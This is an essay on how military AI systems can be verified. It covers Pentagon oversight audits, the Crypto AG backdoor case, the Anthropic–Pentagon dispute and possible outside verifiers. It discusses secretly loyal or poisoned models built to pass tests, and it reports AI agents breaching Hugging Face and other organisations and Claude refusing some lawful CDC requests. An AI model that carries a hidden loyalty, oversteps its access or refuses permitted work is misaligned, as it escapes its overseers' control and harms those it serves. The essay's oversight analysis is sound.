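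In 2023 the Pentagon authorised its Responsible AI Division to employ ten people, and by February 2026 it had filled three of the posts. This figure comes from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026), a report on how the department carries out its own AI principles.

Those principles are six "tenets" in a 2021 memo, covering matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department, including the armed services and several defence agencies, about one AI project each. Some projects recognised targets automatically, and others used AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

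Four of the ten officials said the requirements for their projects were not aligned with the tenets, KJZZ reports. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) makes the stronger claim that none of the requirements for those four projects matched. Seven officials said someone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and the other three did not know. Six of the ten had identified risks in using their systems in operations.

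These answers deserve some caution. Ten projects are too few to represent a department that had reported 378 uses of AI by February and probably had more. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and the tenets are not binding rules. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they come from a memo, not a department instruction. But requirements matter even at an early stage, because engineers build to them and testers test against them. If nobody requires monitoring at the start, it may be hard to add later.

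The officials also helped build the projects they described, which gives them a reason to be generous. Still, three could not say whether monitoring would continue. The auditors asked how the systems were checked but did not test the models, so their findings give no evidence of how any of the ten systems would behave or whom it would serve.

People inside the department already knew much of this. The division's three employees knew how small their staff was. Members of the council that coordinates responsible AI knew that it had not met between late 2024 and August 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that officials in four parts of the department ran into problems during that gap that more collaboration could have helped with. The AI office's own records showed that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan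 for responsible AI were unfinished in April 2026. The auditors contributed mainly by collecting these facts and presenting them to Congress and the public.

The outside auditors, however, finished surveying officials in August 2025 and took another 14 months to report. The department is due to deploy new models within about a month of their release, so auditors working at that pace can assess its general practices but not the model it is currently using.

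The department agreed with the auditors' two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the division's staffing. But its AI office said it was unlikely to fill the vacancies while reorganising. KJZZ reports that neither change had happened by 22 October. Eight days is too short to prove bad faith, but the posts had been available since 2023.

The reorganisation may also make the division, which is meant to find reasons for caution, less independent. Until August 2025 the AI office reported to the deputy secretary of defence. Both now answer to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who wants faster adoption and argued before senators against fixed limits on autonomous weapons.

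Even ten employees might lack the access they need to check a system. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the audit, reports that the Air Force said suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency in their data, algorithms or characteristics. The Marine Corps said that tools for responsible AI were unavailable on classified systems. An owner that cannot examine the supplier's training data, or use its own tools on classified systems, would have little chance of finding a planted loyalty even if it wanted to.

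### The cipher machines that served someone else

Known cases of disloyal military equipment are rare, and Crypto AG is probably the clearest. The Swiss firm sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, which used them to protect diplomatic and military messages. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, owned the firm in equal shares from June 1970, and the CIA owned it alone from 1994, according to Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher equipment. The agencies rigged many of the machines so that they could read the messages.

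Miller (2020) told the story in the *Washington Post* article *The intelligence coup of the century*. He later confirmed in an NPR interview, published by KACU, that the buyers did not know who owned the firm. The buyers could see that the machines encrypted and decrypted messages, but not that they also served a hidden principal. In that respect the machines resemble a secretly loyal AI model, although they had a fixed weakness and made no choices.

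The agencies planned for their customers' tests. According to a BND history quoted in The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century*, rigged algorithms had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests". Any weakness a customer did find had to be easy to pass off as a human or engineering error. Two intelligence services put in writing the kind of planning that the argument from concealment assumes.

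There is no public evidence that any buyer proved with its own tests that the machines were rigged, though buyers were responsible for checking equipment that carried their secrets, and they had the machines in their buildings for decades. Argentina grew suspicious after the Falklands War of 1982, when the British seemed to have been reading its messages. The firm sent its top mathematician, who blamed an outdated device and assured the Argentines that their main machine was unbreakable, and they kept buying. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the firm's salesmen and held him for nine months, but he knew nothing about the firm's true owners. Both governments seem to have become suspicious because their secrets had leaked, not because the machines had failed a test.

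Syria may be a partial exception. It complained about its machines in the 1970s, and Peter Frutiger, an engineer from the firm, apparently fixed the weakness without permission during visits to Damascus. American intelligence noticed that it could no longer read Syrian messages, and the firm dismissed him in 1977. Some of his colleagues later found weak algorithms by studying the designs. These engineers worked for the supplier and had access that buyers lacked, but their managers did not want them to succeed.

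In 2020, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Swiss intelligence had learned by 1993 that foreign services owned the firm and that it exported weak machines. Swiss intelligence did not tell the buyers. Swiss police investigated the firm in the mid-1990s but proved nothing. Outsiders may keep a backdoor secret so they can use it or protect an ally, and those who would report one may fail to find it.

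Proof came from journalists almost fifty years after the agencies bought the firm. Crypto Museum credits reporters from German and Swiss television and the *Post*, working with historians, with obtaining internal CIA and BND documents and publishing in February 2020. Buyers needed help from outside their own governments, but the decisive evidence was the conspirators' internal documents, which testing would not have produced.

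A buyer with first-rate codebreakers might have done better, since experts can analyze a cipher's strength mathematically. Many customers bought from the Swiss firm Crypto AG because they had no such experts. The Soviet Union and China distrusted the firm and never bought from it. The United States today employs many people who could examine a suspect AI model, so it is in a stronger position than Crypto AG's typical customer. A small ally that buys American AI and cannot inspect the weights is in a much weaker position.

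### What the AI laboratories noticed

AI companies have better access to their models than most ministries do, so three incidents in 2026 are evidence of how quickly a well-equipped owner notices when its systems have acted outside their limits. None of the incidents involved a known secret loyalty.

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI was responsible for the agents but did not find that they were probably its own until 20 July, about a week after the attack ended, according to the technical report it published in August.

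OpenAI took much longer to learn of an intrusion into an Australian government portal. It happened in June, and the company found out in August. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in incidents going back to April. Anthropic announced this itself, which suggests it could find the breaches once it looked. Hugging Face's disclosure two weeks earlier may have prompted the search, but the timing alone doesn't prove that.

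These delays suggest that access alone is not enough. Each company could examine its own systems far more closely than Hugging Face or an Australian official could, yet still took days, weeks or months to recognise what had happened. Owners may collect more records than their staff can read, or may not look for the right thing in them until somebody complains. Both companies have since promised outside evaluators more access.

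The incidents also show that self-checking can work well after an alarm. In one case, outsiders gave the warning, and OpenAI had the records needed to explain it. OpenAI was best placed to identify its own agents, and without its help Hugging Face might never have been certain whose they were.

A military would often lack such a warning. When a company's agent breaks into another firm's computers, the victim has experts and a reason to complain publicly. If a targeting system misbehaves, the people affected may be enemy soldiers, whose complaints nobody will believe, or civilians in a country without a working phone network. If an intelligence model is disloyal, the people it harms may not know that anything has happened. Armed forces therefore need stronger internal monitoring than the laboratories had, because outsiders will notice fewer of their problems.

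### Faults that insiders found

Owners do sometimes find embarrassing faults. When the United States entered the Second World War, its submarines carried the Mark 14 torpedo, which often ran too deep or failed to explode. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which had designed and tested the torpedo, blamed the crews for missing. In June 1942 Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in Australia, had torpedoes fired through a fishing net and showed from the holes that they were running about 11 feet too deep. The Navy did not correct the last of the torpedo's major faults until the autumn of 1943. It found the problem without an outsider, but it needed an officer who did not work for the bureau and whose crews were in danger.

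In the 1980s James Burton, an Air Force colonel in the defence secretary's office, found that the Army was making its Bradley armoured vehicle look safer than it was. He later wrote that testers had filled fuel tanks with water so that they would not burn. Although Burton found the fault from inside, Congress had to protect him when the Air Force tried to transfer him to Alaska. It then had to make the Army change its tests by passing a law requiring realistic tests that fire live weapons at such vehicles.

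In 2024 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps evaluated how well Maven, a military AI system, recognised objects. Maven was correct 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, according to War on the Rocks. The corps, an early user of the system, thus documented a serious weakness. But the figures are two years old, and the Pentagon has no independent way to measure whether Maven has improved. It relies heavily on benchmarks from its suppliers.

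The Pentagon's inspector general, who investigates the department from within, also criticised its AI office before Congress's auditors did. The inspector general's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* governance of AI found that the office was late with its AI policy and with a plan for carrying out the department's AI strategy, which left other officials unsure who was responsible for what. The department's comments were due by February 2025. That January, President Trump dismissed the inspector general and more than a dozen others. There is no sign that this evaluation was the reason, but the dismissals show how little protection an internal watchdog may have from the president.

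The insiders who succeeded in these cases were somewhat independent of the people they criticised. Lockwood commanded submarines, Burton came from another service, and the airborne corps used Maven without having built it. All of them were looking for poor performance, which produces missed targets, burned vehicles or wrong labels, and none had to determine whether a system would obey the wrong person.

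### The cases that never become public

Comparing the known successes and failures of owners' checks is misleading, because the successes are less likely to become public. An engineer who finds and repairs a fault has no reason to announce it, and if the weapon is secret she may not be allowed to. A congressional auditor or a journalist who finds the same fault publishes it. Outsiders will therefore appear to find a larger share of faults than they actually do.

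The effect could be large. Suppose owners find a fraction *a* of all faults and make a fraction *u* of those public. Outsiders find a fraction *b* of what the owners missed and publish a fraction *v* of that. The outsiders' share of the publicly known faults is then

(1 − *a*)*bv* / [*au* + (1 − *a*)*bv*].

Suppose owners find 90 per cent of faults but disclose only 5 per cent of those, while outsiders find half of the rest and publish 90 per cent of what they find. Outsiders would then account for half of the publicly known faults. Someone who read only about those cases might conclude that owners miss half of all faults, rather than one in ten.

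The opposite error is just as easy to make, because faults that nobody finds do not become public either. In the example, 5 per cent of all faults stay hidden. If owners and outsiders each found only a tenth of the planted loyalties they had a chance to find, 81 per cent would stay hidden. Crypto AG is known because somebody leaked two agencies' internal histories. Another firm with more careful owners might still be selling rigged machines, and its customers would count as satisfied. Buyers who discovered a rigged machine might also have stopped using it without telling anyone, so the lack of public proof does not show that every buyer's tests failed.

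Paired inspections avoid much of this bias. In the nuclear inspections of 2007 and 2008, the Air Force's own teams and stricter inspectors from outside the service examined the same units, so the gap between their ratings cannot be due to which cases became public. That gap is some of the best evidence that organisations judge themselves too leniently.

A defence ministry could run the same comparison on AI. Two teams, one outside the programme's chain of command, would examine the same models, including some with planted faults. Each team would record its findings before seeing the other's. The ministry could then publish how often each team found the planted faults, without describing any weapon. The Pentagon has published no such comparison for its AI systems.

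## Which outsider could do the verifying?

An outsider is useful only if it can see enough of a military AI system to judge it and has reason to report honestly. An outsider that can declare a weapon unfit also gains some influence over whether the armed forces use it. The candidates are suppliers, legislatures, courts, hired evaluators and other states. The supplier knows a model best before delivery. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon raised the question of how much say a supplier should keep after delivery.

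### Two limits on Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic later built Claude Gov for them, with a looser usage policy than its commercial one. The Claude Gov policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Most of the facts here come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The court found that the Pentagon did not at first regard these limits as a security risk. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

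That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its limits with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December until early March. Amodei argued partly on technical grounds. Anthropic did not think Claude could yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and it thought surveillance law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. He wrote that the company was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations. But Anthropic also gave a non-technical reason, that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

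Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or treat it as indispensable and use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential goods, to make it provide Claude without the limits.

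Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Both men appealed to the chain of command. Trump wrote that the commander-in-chief decides how the military fights, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize a veto over operations. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) temporarily blocked the measures later that month, noting that no American company had received that label before.

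### What a supplier can do to a fielded model

The Pentagon's written case was a four-page memo by Michael. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also wrote that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operational decisions. Michael later said this referred to a meeting in December 2025 where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time whenever it needed an exception to a limit. If his account is right, the complaint was serious, because a commander who has to call a supplier during a battle has lost some control. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy.

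Pentagon regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess supply-chain risks. Michael wrote this assessment while he was negotiating the contract. He said that reorganisations had given his office the job, but this left the official bargaining with the company to judge whether it was a threat.

Anthropic answered with a sworn statement from the head of its government business. A deployed copy of Claude does not change by itself, and the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one and deliver it, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before approving it. Anthropic doesn't supervise those tests and can't see what military users ask. Claude Gov records a risk score for each request, but the company can't read the scores, so it has no technical means of enforcing its two limits and no direct way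 to know whether the military is following them.

The government offered no evidence against this, and its position changed. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned update, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier as a technology than any other black-box model.

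The later argument is better than the first, because a supplier could plant a loyalty in the next version, and ordinary acceptance tests would probably miss it. But this argument applies to every supplier. Judge Rita Lin observed that many companies selling software to the military could try to add unwanted functions undetected. In May the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI companies authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, and War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon's capacity to evaluate models did not grow to match. If the Pentagon feared poisoned updates, it would want to audit all eight companies, but the designation only removed one.

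### Two courts and two definitions

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The statute at issue defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she read it as covering secret acts, not openly stated contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. She cited, among other evidence, an email Michael sent to Amodei the day after the designation, in which he said they were "very close" to a deal. She stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

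The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld that designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude not to perform certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the motive. The majority accepted that the company might have "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In May she had said she saw no evidence of maliciousness, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as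 supply chain risk* quotes her dissent, which says the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

Lin's ruling called the usage policy a purely contractual limit, while the appeals court relied on restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude. Claude has both kinds of limit. In 2025 it refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Nothing in the court record indicates that the agency suspected malice. The episode shows how a supplier's training choices can unintentionally obstruct a government's lawful work.

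The appeals ruling could also discourage suppliers from building models that refuse unlawful orders, because such refusals are restrictions that the supplier trains into the model. The majority wrote of functions that the Pentagon "deems contractually authorized and necessary", which leaves much of the judgement to the Pentagon. It would struggle to convince a judge that it needed a model that would obey an order to fire on parliament, but a cautious supplier might still leave out any refusal that a future defence secretary could object to.

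The case was still open in late November. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The same day, Michael said in a television interview that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *"Definitely" A Supply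 Chain Risk*).

### A check or a second principal?

Anthropic acted as a check in one respect, by telling a powerful customer that Claude was not good enough for a particular use and accepting the loss of the business. But it did not verify anything about how the military used Claude, and by its own evidence it could not have. A supplier that cannot observe whether a customer keeps to a limit has to take the customer's word for it.

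Before delivery, by contrast, the supplier has the weights, the training data and the engineers, which is most of the access that a serious audit needs. But it also has strong reasons not to find a hidden loyalty in its own model, since the discovery would frighten every other customer. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports, in Romanian, that Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and estimates its losses from the exclusion in the billions of dollars. Anthropic's new public shareholders might tolerate one expensive refusal for the sake of its reputation, but they will probably make the next one harder.

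The Pentagon's objection to suppliers' limits is strongest on control. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. An early Lawfare analysis of the dispute also granted that, from the government's point of view, Claude raised some concerns about vendor reliability.

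However, the Pentagon can learn very little about a model's loyalty from an open quarrel with the company that makes it. A company that planned to plant a secret loyalty would want its model in as many headquarters as possible, so it would probably accept "any lawful use" at once. Crypto AG won its customers' trust without arguing over what they could encrypt. The June memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with companies that impose limits. War on the Rocks criticises this for favouring the least demanding suppliers while the department cannot independently verify what any of them deliver.

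A supplier is therefore another possible principal that needs checking, although no auditor can verify a model without the supplier's help. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, an article by a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, proposes that suppliers and the Pentagon develop tests together and approve each model for particular uses rather than for government work in general. Developing tests together should improve tests of accuracy, but it would be a mistake for tests of loyalty, because a supplier that helps write the test knows what its model would have to hide to pass.

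### Legislatures

An elected legislature has a much better claim than a company to limit what the armed forces do. It also has its own reason to care whom the machines obey, since a coup would probably be directed against it. However, it depends on the executive for access.

Members of Congress are allowed to see classified material, but they can't examine a model themselves, and secrecy rules may exclude the staff who could. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney about a secret surveillance programme. Rockefeller was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and the rules did not let him consult his staff or counsel. He wrote that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the programme. A senator briefed on the loyalty of a targeting model would be in much the same position.

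The same committee later showed that a legislature with enough staff and time can carry out a large investigation. Its investigators spent years reading more than six million pages of CIA records about the agency's interrogation of prisoners. They had to work in a building and on a computer network that the CIA provided, and in 2014 the agency's inspector general found that CIA employees had improperly gained access to the committee's side of the network. Auditors of a military model would probably also have to work on the ministry's computers, because the ministry would not let the model's weights leave. They would need some way to stop the ministry from watching their tests, since the names they tried would show whom they suspected.

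Congress does not always use the access it has. The statute in the California case required Hegseth to tell the relevant committees which milder measures he had considered before designating Anthropic. He sent six identical notices that did not discuss any, and Lin noted that Congress did not ask for more. The Government Accountability Office has more technical staff than a committee, but its recent review of the Pentagon's AI principles did not test any models. Legislators could ask for regular information without waiting for a dispute. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large AI suppliers to the Pentagon, which would be a step toward that.

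A legislature controls the military mainly through funding, which works slowly. It can refuse to pay for next year's drones, but it can't ground a fleet during a battle, so legislative inspection interferes less with command than a supplier's veto would. However, a majority loyal to the president might choose an auditor who finds nothing, or a hostile majority might leak a real flaw to embarrass him. Letting both main parties help choose the auditor and see the results would reduce each risk.

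### Courts

Without Anthropic's lawsuit, the public might never have learned that the company could not see or switch off the military's copies of Claude. A court can make both sides produce documents, and neither side can dismiss the judge. But no judge examined the model. Judge Lin accepted Anthropic's description of its access because the government did not contest it, which is normal when a court decides a case without a trial. If both sides had wanted to hide the same fact, the ruling probably would not have exposed it.

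A court also has to wait for somebody to sue. Anthropic knew that the Pentagon had harmed it and could afford lawyers. The victims of a secretly disloyal model wouldn't know they had a case, and even if they did, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege. Judges are reluctant to interfere with a war, too. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed a financial risk to one company against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

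Secrecy alone need not rule out judges as verifiers. Since 1978 the United States has had a special court that examines classified applications for surveillance, usually after hearing only from the government. The court can miss serious errors this way. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, and the court had approved all four. A similar court could order an audit of a military model and enforce the auditor's access. But if it heard only from the ministry's engineers, it would be unlikely to discover what they had left out.

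### Hired evaluators

Private evaluators can have the skills that legislators and judges lack, but they need clearances. Clearing a single engineer takes most of a year, according to War on the Rocks, and by then the supplier may have replaced the model. The executive also decides who gets a clearance. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to one, so the executive could keep out an evaluator it disliked without saying that it objected to the audit.

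The United States already has outside scientists with security clearances. The best-known group, JASON, has advised the government on secret technical questions since 1960. In 2019 the Pentagon's research and engineering office let the group's contract lapse, and JASON survived because the agency that looks after nuclear warheads became its sponsor. The June memorandum called for a reserve corps of outside technical experts, but Congress has yet to fund it, according to War on the Rocks. If the corps belongs to the Pentagon, it will bring in outside knowledge, but its members will answer to the department while they serve.

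Money can also bias an evaluator without anyone giving an improper instruction. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in a field experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under these rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

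The same rules could work for military AI. A legislature or another body outside the ministry could assign and pay evaluators from a pool of people with security clearances, and a second team could repeat some of their tests. Loyalty is harder to check than pollution, because a second inspector can accurately remeasure a chimney's emissions with a probe, while nobody has an equally reliable test for loyalty. Planting known faults in some of the models would partly make up for this.

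### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Two arrangements from September 2026 would put outsiders closer to the models. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dated 12 September, committed Anthropic to accepting embedded third-party evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding.

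Both arrangements concern what AI companies do. As reported, neither gives an evaluator or auditor a right to enter the Pentagon's classified networks, read the military's requests or examine what the armed forces add to a model after buying it. The Anthropic litigation suggests that this gap is large, because if Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, an evaluator in its offices could not either.

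Companies' promises to admit outside evaluators might still help detect loyalties that somebody plants before delivery. An evaluator who watches training from inside the company could catch a suspicious change to the data that no one could find in the finished weights. The argument from inheritance requires this kind of early access. Whether the promises allow it depends on details such as who selects the evaluators, whether they may see versions built for the military, and whom they may tell. A promise that covers only a public chatbot would not help a general verify a military model.

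Coverage is also uneven. Of the four companies whose models have replaced Anthropic's in the Pentagon's work, only OpenAI is known to have promised embedded evaluators. All four signed the accord, but Palantir, which runs Maven, and the weapons maker Anduril did not. Under the accord, Google's auditor might find nothing wrong with a model that another contractor later alters.

### Why inspectors could tell missiles apart

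Rival states have inspected each other's weapons before, sometimes very successfully. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American inspectors visited Soviet bases that housed permitted SS-25 missiles to make sure that no sealed canister held a banned SS-20. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so the neutrons that came through the canister formed a different pattern for each missile. Inspectors could measure the pattern without opening the canister or learning how the warhead worked.

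The method worked because the signal came from the feature that distinguished the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, so the Soviet Union could not easily remove the signal and keep the feature. The signal also revealed little else, so Moscow could safely let Americans measure it. And because missiles take a long time to build, nobody could turn an SS-25 into an SS-20 in the hours after an inspection.

Model weights lack all three advantages. Two models of the same design take up the same number of bytes and run on the same chips, whether or not one of them has a hidden loyalty. An inspector who searches the weights for a hidden loyalty could leave with a copy of the whole system. And an army can load different weights in minutes.

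Nuclear inspection offers a partial answer to the secrecy problem. In the 1990s American, Russian and international experts began developing an "information barrier", a device that measures a warhead and shows the inspector only whether it passed. Two states could try something similar for AI, with a computer they both trust running an agreed test on the weights and reporting only the result. That would keep the weights secret, but it would still require a working test for loyalty, which nobody has.

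### Looking for the human instead

Proposals for verifying military AI are therefore mostly meant to establish whether a machine or a person controls a weapon, rather than what a model is disposed to do.

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests inspecting only part of a system. Engineers would divide a drone's software into closed "quarantine zones" and open "verification zones". Navigation and target recognition could stay closed, while the part that fires the weapon would be open. Inspectors would trace where a firing command can come from. They must assume AI could send it if it can come from a closed zone, but if it can come only from an open zone, they can follow it back to a human operator. This would let the owner keep most of its secrets, and the inspectors wouldn't have to understand a neural network.

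The owner could change the software after the inspectors leave. Mittelsteadt suggests two possible checks for engineers to investigate. One compares cryptographic fingerprints of the code, much as attestation does, and the other monitors the faint radiation that electronics give off as they run a program. The radiation is a physical signal of a sort, but it could show only that something had changed since the inspection, not whether the original software was loyal. Mittelsteadt borrows a standard from the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who wanted verification to expose any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond.

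Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, gives up on advance inspection of armed drones. He thinks that armies will refuse to show their control software, and that they could upload a different version soon afterwards if they did. He would check each attack after it happened, under a treaty that required a responsible human to control every one:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The weapon keeps its own record of when it fired.
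2. A program computes a cryptographic fingerprint, called a hash, from each record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. An international body collects the hashes, while the army keeps the records.
4. Months later, when the records have lost their military value, the body asks for some of them and checks that they still produce the same hashes.

The body could choose attacks at random or pick suspicious ones, such as those in which the system reacted faster than a person could. If one attack in a hundred had no human control, and the records of those attacks would show it, examining 300 random records would give the body a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one violation, by the 3/*n* rule. In a campaign of 13,000 attacks, the body would need about one record in 43, which a small staff could manage.

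The scheme is weakest in assuming that the records would show a violation. A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the record since the attack, but not that the record was honest. An army could film a soldier at a console whose controls are not connected to anything. It would have to do so convincingly for every unlawful attack and submit the hash almost immediately, which makes cheating harder but not impossible. Altmann says that researchers still need to study cheating systematically. Even an honest record may show an operator approving targets as fast as they appear, which formally meets the rule but defeats its purpose.

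A check that takes months might also fail Nitze's test. The air campaign against Iran lasted 38 days, so an inspector who waited six months would have reported after it ended. The prospect of exposure could still deter a government that cares about its reputation. Political agreement is further off. Altmann counted more than 100 states in favour of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and 10 against, but the forum where they have been negotiating acts only by consensus.

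### What a rival wants to know

A drone can comply with such a treaty and still be disloyal. If a military plotter personally approves every attack on his own capital, the records will show that he complied. Treaty inspectors would be checking whether a person approved each attack, and they might have no reason to look further.

A rival has good reason to want the other side's weapons under control, because a machine that fires by mistake could start a war that neither government wants. It has much less reason to want them loyal. If its inspectors found a hidden flaw that would make enemy drones hesitate, the rival would gain more by keeping it secret than by reporting it, so the owner could not take the inspectors' silence as reassurance. A warning might not help either, since the rival could give a false one to get the owner to withdraw a good weapon.

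The main exception is a hidden loyalty that both sides fear. Neither Washington nor Beijing would want a nuclear early-warning model that secretly served a third country or a reckless general. Even then, a rival would want that loyalty removed but might be content to leave others in place. An ally has better motives, as Israel showed when it reported the fault in the Patriot's clock. But an ally that depends on American weapons may hesitate to press for access, and it may also want to secretly build its own interests into a shared system.

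The table compares the candidates as they are now. Combining them would fill some of the gaps. For example, a legislature could appoint cleared evaluators, and a court could enforce their access to the supplier's training records.

| Candidate | What it could see | Whose interest it serves | New hold or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Weights and training before delivery; little or nothing of military use | Its owners and its own principles | Could plant a loyalty or restrict lawful uses |
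| Legislature and its auditors | Classified records, if the executive cooperates | Voters, and the majority party | Control of money; leaks; capture by the president's party |
| Court | Whatever the parties to a case must produce | The law | Orders that bind the military; defers in wartime and depends on a plaintiff |
| Evaluator hired by the ministry | Potentially everything, once cleared | Whoever renews the contract | Knows the system's flaws; the ministry can drop it |
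| Embedded evaluator or accord auditor | The company's work, on terms still largely unsettled | Depends on who selects and pays | Might influence training; voluntary access that a company could withdraw |
| Rival state or treaty body | Firing controls, or records of past attacks | Avoiding accidental war; for a rival, also military advantage | Espionage, false alarms and silence about useful flaws |
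| Allied state | What it shares or operates jointly | Its own security, which partly overlaps | Could favour itself; may be too dependent to complain |
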